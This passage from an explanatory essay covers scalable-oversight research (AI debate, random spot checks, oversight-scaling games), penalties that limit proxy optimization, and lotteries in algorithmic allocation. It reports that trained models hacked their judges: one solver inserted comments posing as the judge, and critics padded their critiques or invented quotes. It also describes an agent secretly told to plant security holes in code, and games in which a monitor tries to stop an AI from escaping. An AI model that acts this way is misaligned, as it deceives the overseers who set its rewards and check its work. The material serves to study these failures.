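Attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each debt case. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company collecting the debt. In 4% of these cases, they found a defect that should have prevented the ruling altogether, such as a debt too old to sue over.

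They then built an assistant from a language model. For each requirement, the assistant extracts relevant quotes from the filings, confirms that the quotes appear there, and then recommends whether to treat the requirement as met. The reviewer sees the recommendation with the quotes beside it.

Sixty-six law students tested the assistant, each reviewing 12 cases with or without it. Students who had the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 26% less time. They were 95% accurate at checking whether the evidence supported the balance claimed, compared with 86% for those without it. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some. They did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements.

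Worledge and colleagues distinguish between explaining how a system reached its conclusion and showing evidence for the conclusion. Most of the explanations that failed in earlier studies were of the first kind, which readers cannot easily test. A reader can check a quote from a court filing in seconds, though finding it among 55 pages may take minutes. The students also had a checklist, fresh training and up to ten minutes per case, so the result may not carry over to attorneys with less time.

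### Debate, step by step

All the evidence in a debt case is in the file, and a trained person can understand it. But a reviewer who cannot follow a long mathematical proof gains little from seeing a quote from it. Errors the reviewer misses do more harm when the verdict serves as a training reward, because the model learns to produce more of them. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let weaker judges reliably supervise more capable systems.

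Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of scalable oversight in 2018. Two AI models argue, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who could not find an error alone might recognize it once the opposing model pointed it out.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.) Each round of training worked as follows:

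1. The model receives a mathematics problem and writes a solution.
2. The same model, with different instructions, writes a short critique of the solution.
3. A weaker model that does not change during training reads both and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times.
4. The share of votes in favour, r, becomes the solver's reward, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
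5. Reinforcement learning makes solutions and critiques that earned high rewards more likely in future.

A little algebra shows what the critic is supposed to achieve. Let a be the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and b the share of incorrect ones. A solver that is right with probability p can expect a reward of

pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

The solver can raise this reward by getting better at mathematics, which increases p, or at misleading the judge, which increases b. If the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of incorrect ones, a ten-point improvement in accuracy raises the reward by only 0.03. If a critic exposes enough errors to lower these rates to 85% and 20%, the same improvement raises it by 0.065, and deception becomes less rewarding.

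Without a critic, the solver learned to hack the judge. It inserted comments written as if by the judge, or declared the problem flawed. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, these behaviours mostly did not develop. The solver reached 74.7% accuracy on new problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to set the rewards. The critic made only a small difference to peak accuracy, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic and declined without one. Without an answer key, a developer would not know when to stop training to avoid that decline.

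The critic could hack the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favored, and won almost every debate. In the formula, a and b then both fall towards zero, so the solver gains almost nothing by being right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which left less room to explain a subtle error. They think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. They also discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

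Accuracy fell when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it voted. The critic began inventing quotes and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the ordinary judge, although the solver's replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

### One critique, or many small checks

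A full debate may be unnecessary if the aim is only to judge an existing answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model defends its answer unopposed. The judges had to decide whether programs and solutions to visual logic puzzles were correct. Their score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

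Debate raised the score by 14.0 to 15.7 points for three of five pairs of models and had no significant effect for the other two. One of the gains fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read, much as people do when they defer to an algorithm. One judge did its own checking in at least 67% of the correct verdicts examined when there was no critic, but in at most 31% when there was one.

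Elasky and colleagues found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that a reply from the solver did not help their ordinary judge. Elasky and colleagues tested only models that were already trained, though, so further rounds might still be useful in training.

Task decomposition instead breaks a difficult judgment into checks that a person can carry out. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of someone reviewing a conference schedule. It is hard to confirm at a glance that a large schedule has no conflicts, but easy to check whether one speaker is free at one time. The reviewer picks checks partly at random, so the model cannot steer every check away from a problem. If any check fails, the reviewer rejects the schedule.

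Suppose that a false claim would fail at least 20% of the possible checks, and that the reviewer never misses a failure. The chance that the claim survives n random checks is at most

0.8ⁿ

which is 4.4% for 14 checks. But reviewers also make mistakes on sound items. One who wrongly fails 1% of them will reject a true claim 13% of the time over 14 checks, and one who wrongly fails 5% will reject it about half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the number of checks as a compromise between the two kinds of error. Random checks are also a poor way to find a single flaw, since 14 checks of a proof with one bad step in 1,000 would find it less than 2% of the time. In an earlier experiment they cite, each person saw only one step of an argument, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

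### As the gap in ability grows

Developers need to know how much more capable a system can become before its overseers fail. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimated this with four games in which language models played both the overseer and the opponent it tries to stop. A judge hears a debate, villagers look for a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, a reviewer looks for a backdoor planted in a program, and a monitor tries to prevent an AI system from escaping in a simulated story.

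The researchers gave every model two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They used the Elo system from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry model in different units:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general score was 400 points higher than the overseer's. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one that then oversees the next, and oversight must succeed at every step.

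| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who flips a coin between two debaters is right half the time. Random play almost never succeeds in the other games, which makes debate look much safer by comparison. More encouragingly, on three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at winning as debaters. The percentages are poor forecasts of how a dangerous system would behave, because Engels and colleagues obtained them by extending fitted lines and used ordinary models told to play a part as opponents.

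### Agreement instead of argument

Debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, whether or not they are right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead asked two models to settle their disagreement. In each turn, both models look for the crux, the claim on which they differ, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker model reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

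The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. Judges were correct 62.1% of the time after this procedure and 49.2% after a debate. Choosing between the two models' answers at random would have been correct 50% of the time.

The improvement came almost entirely from the models being judged. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. Always trusting the better of the two models would have given 64.6%, slightly more than the procedure achieved. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and say that the method is vulnerable if the models are not. A judge who accepts whatever two models agree on offers no protection if both are mistaken or both are lying. In a further test, debate worked slightly better than agreement when the judge was stronger.

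### Human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studies whether debate can change a mistaken belief. Across several experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. About half began with a false belief. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

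Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% when people consulted a single model that argued for one answer. The debate group had started lower, so it had more room to improve. Choosing at random would have raised its accuracy to 50%, and with only about 90 people in the group, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate together did not improve accuracy.

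Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop may have been due to chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is easy to misread, because Claude Sonnet 4 was still more accurate after the debate than the people were. It knew more than they did at the start, so it had more correct answers that a persuasive argument for the wrong side could change.

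### Where the results conflict

| Experiment | What the judge had to assess | Did the opponent have to disagree? | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Solutions to mathematics problems | No, but it was paid to | The solver hacked the judge less |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programs and logic puzzles | No | Better verdicts in three of five pairs |
| Jiang and colleagues | Graduate-level questions | Yes | About as good as a coin flip |
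| Carro and colleagues | Claims about unfamiliar developments | Yes | People improved, AI judges varied |

The clearest successes with AI judges came on work the judge could check against the problem itself. For example, if a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can work through that input. But a judge who knows nothing about supersonic aircraft can only compare how plausible two accounts of their history sound. Forcing one side to defend a falsehood probably also matters, because a critic that is free to agree gives the judge information by agreeing.

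Jiang and colleagues suggest that weak judges do better when the experts agree first, whereas Elasky and colleagues find that debate can help a weak judge a lot. Both may be right, because judges can be weak in different ways. A critic helps a judge that cannot find an error but can confirm one when it is pointed out. A judge that can do neither has to trust the models, so the result depends on whether they are trustworthy.

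Nobody has yet shown that debate training works on tasks where correct answers are unavailable, which are the tasks for which developers would most need it. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect on these tasks.

### Arguments that an institution has to answer

Institutions that make decisions about people could also use critics. The Los Angeles assistant advises a reviewer, but in most cases nobody speaks for the defendant. A court could have a second model look for the strongest objection to each claim and show it to the attorney with quotes from the filings. By Elasky and colleagues' test, this would help only if the model found defects that the attorney would have missed and the attorney checked them. The court could measure both by planting known defects in old cases. Green would require similar evidence from any agency that relies on human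 review.

Computational argumentation offers a more formal way to handle objections. In Phan Minh Dung's 1995 version, a dispute is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A simple procedure first accepts every argument that has no attackers. It then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, accepts every argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

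Suppose a lender rejects an applicant because of an unpaid debt. The applicant replies that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, which attacks the lender's argument. The lender answers that the date of birth matches, which attacks the reply. If neither side adds anything, the lender's answer stands, the applicant's reply fails and the rejection stands. But if the applicant shows that a clerk typed the date incorrectly, the lender's answer fails, the reply stands again and the rejection loses its support.

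Leofante and colleagues (2024) propose computational argumentation as a basis for AI systems whose decisions people can contest. Both sides would have a record of which objections the institution had answered, and an appeal could start from the exact point of disagreement. But someone would still have to check the evidence for claims, such as that a clerk mistyped a date, and decide which arguments count as attacks on others.

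Debate could also help auditors look for bias. One model would argue that a system treats a group unfairly, and another would defend the system by trying to explain the difference in treatment. For the health algorithm, the defender could have cited the nearly equal costs, and the critic could have cited the unequal numbers of chronic conditions, which an auditor could then have counted. If the models could see only scores and costs, they might not have found the problem.

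### Disputes about facts and disputes about targets

How many chronic conditions a patient has is a factual question, and a judge who hears a good critic is more likely to answer it correctly. Whether a hospital should put its sickest patients first or try to prevent expensive crises is a question about what the target should be. The judge could learn from a debate which patients each choice would leave out, but hearing it would not give the judge the right to choose for everyone else.

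Disputes over child welfare divide in the same way. A family may say that one of the past cases in its file belongs to another household, and a supervisor can look it up. The worker who saw a family's six past cases as the agency's failures was disputing what the record meant, not its accuracy. A supervisor persuaded by that argument could override one recommendation but could not change what the model predicts. College admissions raise a similar difficulty. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes admissions decisions as weighing criteria that cannot be measured on a common scale, with no single correct answer.

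In alignment, confusing the two kinds of dispute could cause harm. If developers train a model on the verdicts of debates about values, whatever the judge finds persuasive becomes the target, although nobody has decided that it should. Better critics would not solve this, since the judge could understand every argument and still hold views that the people affected reject. Developers could use debate only for factual questions about a target that others have set, such as whether an answer follows a public constitution.

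Green proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that human reviewers can do what the agency expects of them, and win public approval. People with the authority to change the algorithm's target would then consider whether it is the right one. Sometimes the reviewers' own institution has that authority. The Los Angeles assistant can find the sworn statement that supports a debt, but the court's judges decide what kind of statement is good enough, and several are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules.

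## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimized

Even after the right people have settled on a target, the proxy for it will contain undiscovered errors. Conservative optimization limits the harm from these errors without requiring anyone to find them. It keeps a system close to familiar behaviour or makes it rely less on uncertain scores. But the system gives up some of the improvement a good proxy would have brought, and its safety depends on the baseline policy, the existing behaviour from which these methods measure departures.

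### A penalty for leaving the baseline

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the quantity that training maximizes as

average proxy score − β × KL(trained model ‖ baseline)

The KL divergence again measures how far training has moved the model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers often adjust it during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value. The best response to this objective is to give each answer y a probability proportional to

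p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the probability that the baseline gives to the answer and r(y) is its proxy score. If β is 1, a one-point lead in score makes an answer 2.7 times as likely, relative to the others, as it was under the baseline. If β is 0.1, the same lead makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

Suppose the baseline writes a certain bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model wrongly scores it 10 points above every other answer, all of which score the same. The trained model then gives the bad answer about 1.5% of the time with β at 2, and 69% of the time with β at 1. The penalty has to be strong relative to the reward model's largest errors, and the developer doesn't know how large those are. But a very strong penalty holds back the baseline's rare excellent answers as much as its rare bad ones.

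### Pessimism where evaluators disagree

Pessimism is more selective, since it lowers only the scores of answers whose quality is uncertain. A developer can train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared two pessimistic rules with averaging the models' scores. One rule takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models from the average.

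Suppose ten reward models all give answer A 6 points, while eight of them give answer B 8 points and two give it 2. B ranks higher if the scores are averaged (6.8 to 6), but A ranks higher if only the lowest score counts (6 to 2). B's scores have a variance of 6.4, so A also ranks higher under the variance rule once the multiplier exceeds 1/8.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all of these rules are special or limiting cases of one formula:

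pessimistic score = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here E averages over the possible values of the score r, such as those from the ten reward models. When β is large the result is close to the ordinary average, and as β approaches zero it approaches the lowest score. For answer B it gives 6.5 points with β at 10 and 3.6 with β at 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula simplifies to

average − variance / (2β)

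Hahami and colleagues propose using the same β as in the KL penalty, so that developers do not have to tune another setting. Their mathematical argument assumes that the spread of the reward models' scores reflects how wrong those scores may be. With only five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. The simplified formula can also be too pessimistic. With β at 0.5, it gives answer B 0.4 points, although none of the ten models scored that answer below 2.

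*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports no overoptimization in best-of-n selection under either pessimistic rule. Plain averaging led to overoptimization when the preference data contained 25% label noise. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

Disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error that they all share, so some researchers look for other signs of error. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a single reward model. For each answer, they work out how small a change to the model would move the answer's score from above the batch average to below it, or the reverse. They give less weight in training to answers for which a small change is enough.

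Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they use the size of its error as a penalty. They tested this by generating up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem with a 3-billion-parameter language model. When they selected answers by the reward model's score alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with all 512 answers. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% with all 512.

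On a set of harder reasoning tasks, using the reward model to pick one of 512 answers gave a correct answer only 1.7% of the time. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer gave 22.1%. Pessimism can therefore reduce the damage from a bad proxy and still do worse than ignoring the proxy.

### Choosing at random from the best options

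Quantilization limits optimization without using a penalty. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. The system starts from a baseline distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score and draws at random from the top fraction q, keeping the baseline's relative probabilities. When q is 1, the system imitates the baseline, and as q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary optimizer.

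Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the baseline and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Cutting away everything outside the top fraction q can raise the probability of what remains by a factor of at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), zero or more, that the proxy omits. The expected hidden cost is then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

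The last sum is the baseline's own expected hidden cost, so the quantilizer multiplies that cost by at most 1/q.

Suppose, for example, that one in 10,000 of the plans a person might propose causes a hidden loss of $1 million, that the rest cause none, and that the disastrous plans have the highest proxy scores. The baseline's expected loss is $100. An optimizer that finds the disastrous plans loses $1 million every time. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 draws from the top 1% of plans, of which one in 100 is disastrous, so its expected loss is $10,000. With q at 0.1, the expected loss is $1,000. Both are the largest expected losses that the bound allows for those values of q.

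Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee. The chosen answer is one of n draws from the baseline, so its expected hidden harm cannot exceed the expected total for all n draws. Picking the best of 100 answers therefore gives at most 100 times the expected harm of a single draw. The bound is too loose to be useful when n is 60,000.

The guarantee holds only if hidden effects can do harm but not good. If half of ordinary plans did $1 million of hidden good and half did $1 million of hidden harm, the baseline's average hidden effect would be zero, but the top tenth by proxy score could consist entirely of harmful plans. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer has no guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, while plain imitation still has one.

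Carey also tested quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and an ordinary optimizer made the robot lean until it fell over. In another, a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points. Quantilizers did better than the optimizers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task when q was 0.01, and they did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

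MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Long tasks may be difficult for them because increases in probability multiply across steps. A system that chooses each of ten steps separately from the top tenth can make a sequence of steps up to ten billion times as likely as under the baseline. Choosing among whole plans avoids this but requires a baseline distribution over whole plans.

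### Errors too large for a KL penalty

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become, whereas a KL penalty limits only an average across actions. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, this average can stay small while the proxy score rises without limit. A heavy tail means that extreme values get rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve.

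Suppose that the chance of an error above t points is 1/t³. A model can raise its average score by at least 10 points by writing answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behaving as before. The baseline would write such answers once in a billion times. The KL divergence is only

0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.15

If the model aims for errors above a million, it needs them in only one answer in 100,000, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 points would take a divergence of at least 50. In the heavy-tailed case, the proxy score rises sharply while the quality of nearly all the answers stays the same. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could not do this, because it can make an answer at most 100 times as likely, and the model above made some answers ten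 million times as likely.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, however, weakening the KL penalty can keep raising true quality. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models, partly by searching for text strings with extreme scores. The scores looked light-tailed on the whole. Outputting their highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points.

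This evidence is only partly reassuring, because the errors probably depend on quality. Suppose a reward model is accurate on excellent and terrible answers but makes large errors in both directions on mediocre ones. Even if its errors averaged zero at every level of quality, the highest scores would still go mostly to mediocre answers that it happened to overrate. Kwa and colleagues think some such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

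Developers could cap the reward to remove heavy tails. This works if extreme scores are always mistakes, but some targets do have extreme values. For example, a trading system with a cap on negative rewards could receive the same penalty for a bad day as for bankruptcy.

### Penalizing where the behaviour leads

Another weakness of the usual penalty is that it compares actions one at a time, so it can miss small changes that add up. This happened in a simulation of insulin dosing whose proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. The trained system gave slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step, so its actions looked almost normal, but patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

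Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare how often two systems reach each combination of situation and action. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of (p/p₀ − 1) over what the trained system does

where p and p₀ are the frequencies of a situation and action under the trained system and the baseline. Because this formula averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, rare behaviour is very expensive. The model that exploited heavy-tailed errors in 1% of its answers had a KL divergence of 0.15, but its χ² is about 100,000.

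If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the baseline, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

with each gain measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the baseline. If the right side is above zero, the system must have improved on the baseline. A more accurate proxy needs a weaker penalty, because 1 − r² shrinks as r approaches 1.

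The experiments reused three of Pan and colleagues' simulations and added a language model. Higher numbers are better:

| True reward | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
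| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | not tested |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. The χ² penalty did best in all four columns, though its lead was small for the language model, where the two ways of comparing behaviour are equivalent because only a single answer is judged. The difference between them should matter more for agents that take many steps. In the pandemic simulation, the χ² penalty achieved only about a ninth of the possible improvement. These figures also overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that worked best on the true reward, which a real developer usually cannot see.

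### Caution that may have backfired

Developers often train a model in stages. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious first stage made the next one less safe, although it seems reasonable to expect the opposite. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on human preferences, with a weak, medium or strong pull towards the original model. They then trained each copy further against three small reward models, using school mathematics problems so that they could check the answers.

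Their measure of damage adds up how much more the proxy score grew than accuracy did. It was 31.1 for the least conservative copy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

That is weak evidence for a general rule, because three results in random order would rise steadily one time in six. The more conservative copies also had a stronger penalty in the second stage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the first. The proposed explanation was that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied and less like the reward models' training data, but the measurements contradict this. The three copies' answers were almost equally varied, and the most conservative copy's were the closest to the training data. Still, keeping a model close to a baseline under one proxy does not guarantee that it will avoid reward hacking under the next, so developers should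 measure reward hacking again at each stage.

### Adjusting caution as harm occurs

How strong should a penalty be? Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let experience decide. Several weaker overseers rate each action that an agent is considering, including a baseline action such as doing nothing. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ × Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

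U(a) is the agent's own score for action a, qᵢ is the rating from overseer i, a₀ is the baseline action and λ is the strength of the penalty. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the rate of harm that the operator will accept and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.05, λ rises by 0.95η after a harmful action and falls by 0.05η after a harmless one. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of a harmful one.

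The guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. Over T actions, the average loss equals α plus (final λ − initial λ)/(ηT). λ cannot keep rising, because above some level λ̄ the agent always chooses the baseline action, which the method assumes to be harmless, and λ then falls again. So

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/T

where λ₀ is the initial value. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.1 after 11,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the tasks. But it requires overseers to rate every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. If they can barely distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, λ̄ is very large and the bound takes a long time to become useful.

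Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent wrote three solutions to each problem, with different amounts of effort. About half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security hole in the most thorough solution. A weaker model, called ten times, rated the solutions, and the least thorough one served as the baseline.

| | Solutions with a planted security hole | Problems solved |
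|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm stayed close to the chosen level, even though the overseers were weaker than the agent. But when that level was 5%, the agent kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the baseline from no oversight.

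The method allows harm up to an average of α, so after a long run of harmless actions the penalty weakens and the agent takes more risks until something goes wrong. That may be acceptable for minor mistakes that someone soon notices. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because these could occur without pushing the average above α and the system could react only afterwards.

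### Lotteries for scarce places

Institutions that choose people can also limit optimization by holding a lottery among qualified applicants. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base their case for randomizing partly on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. If two patients need the same kidney, one with a 51% chance of survival and the other with a 49% chance, always choosing the patient with the higher chance gives the other no chance of getting the kidney, although their claims are almost equal. Broome would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim.

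The same rule looks much worse if the chances are 99% and 1%, an objection that Jain and colleagues take from the philosopher Brad Hooker. So they also propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest candidates get places outright and only those near the cutoff enter the draw.

Uncertainty in the scores is another argument for choosing at random among applicants near the cutoff. When many employers use the same hiring software, a person it underrates may be rejected everywhere. If four employers each gave that person an independent 50% chance, the risk of being rejected by all four would be about 6%. Someone just above the cutoff would now face the same risk, but if the software cannot reliably tell the two apart, the quality of hires would fall only slightly.

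Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on Swiss records of unemployed people. The aim was to give job-search help to those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year, with enough places for a quarter of them. Choosing the people with the highest predictions was right about 63% of the time. Giving out half the places by lottery near the cutoff lowered this by only 0.8%, because the predictions were weak. They do not recommend lotteries everywhere. Criminal courts, for example, should decide each case on its own facts, because defendants are not competing for a limited number of acquittals.

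A lottery also weakens the effect of label bias. In the care program with 300 places, the proxy underrates everyone in group B by half a standard deviation. Instead of taking the top 3%, the program could draw patients at random from the top 30%. This is quantilization with q at 0.3 and a lottery of the whole population as the baseline, so nobody's chance of getting a place is more than about 3.3 times their chance in the baseline lottery.

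| How the program fills 300 places | Group B's share | Average need (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy scores | 24% | 2.2 |
| Lottery among the top 10% | 29% | 1.7 |
| Lottery among the top 30% | 36% | 1.1 |
| Lottery among everyone | 50% | 0 |
| Highest scores on a corrected proxy | 50% | 2.3 |

Widening the selection raises group B's share because the two groups are less unequal nearer the middle of the distribution. But the lottery among the top 30% reaches only about 30 of the 300 people with the greatest need, while ranking by the biased proxy reaches 222. The lottery also treats the groups unequally, since people in A enter the draw if their need is above 0.29 and people in B only if it is above 0.79. Correcting the proxy gives B half the places and also raises the average need of those selected.

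A partial lottery reduces average need among those selected by less, but it does almost nothing about the bias. If the program gave 150 places to the highest scorers and drew the other 150 from the next 300 people, average need would fall only to about 2.1, but B would gain just one place, getting 73 instead of 72. Such a lottery protects individuals from small errors near the cutoff but cannot correct an error that lowers a whole group's scores.

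### When the baseline is unjust

The main objection to conservative methods is that staying near the baseline preserves whatever injustice the baseline contains. Suppose the care program uses its own past admissions as the baseline. The old rule never admitted the 78 people in B whose need lies between 1.88 and 2.19, so their probability under the baseline is zero. A quantilizer can multiply that probability by 1/q, but it stays zero. Any policy that admits them has infinite KL divergence from the baseline. In the real health study, a penalty for departing from the old list would have penalized the switch to a better label.

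Similarly, if a language model has learned stereotypes from human writing, a penalty for moving away from that model also slows efforts to train them out. Overman and Bayati's method goes further and assumes the baseline's loss is zero. In their software test, the baseline left 88% of the problems unsolved, and none of those failures counted as harm. A welfare agency that used "pay nothing" as its safe action would likewise record no harm when it left eligible families without money.

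Defenders can reply that the baseline need not be current practice. It could be a lottery, or a policy that has already corrected a known bias. This answers part of the objection, but someone must still judge which baseline is fair, and neither a formula that limits divergence nor a better reward model can resolve that question.

Even with a fair baseline, the guarantees apply only to averages. In the care program, the proxy's correlation with need is 0.97. If the baseline is a lottery across the whole population, Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees that the 300 people with the highest proxy scores have an average need at least 0.9 standard deviations above the population's. The actual figure is 2.2, well above that minimum, yet group B still loses half its places.

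Conservative methods are therefore a poor substitute for correcting a known error, but they can guard against the errors that remain. If the care program corrected its proxy and then filled half its places by a lottery near the cutoff, group B would get half the places, and average need would be about 2.2, the same as when the program ranked everyone by the biased proxy.

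## Declining to automate or to release

An organization that corrects a proxy, audits it, or limits how strongly a system optimizes for it assumes that the system should exist. The organization can also decide not to build the system, or to switch it off. An AI developer can decline to train a model, keep it inside the company, or offer it only for certain tasks.

### Forecasts about individuals

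Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that "predictive optimization", a common kind of automated decision-making, is illegitimate unless its developer can show otherwise. The term covers systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. Narayanan, who judged the fairness movement "only minimally effective", is a co-author.

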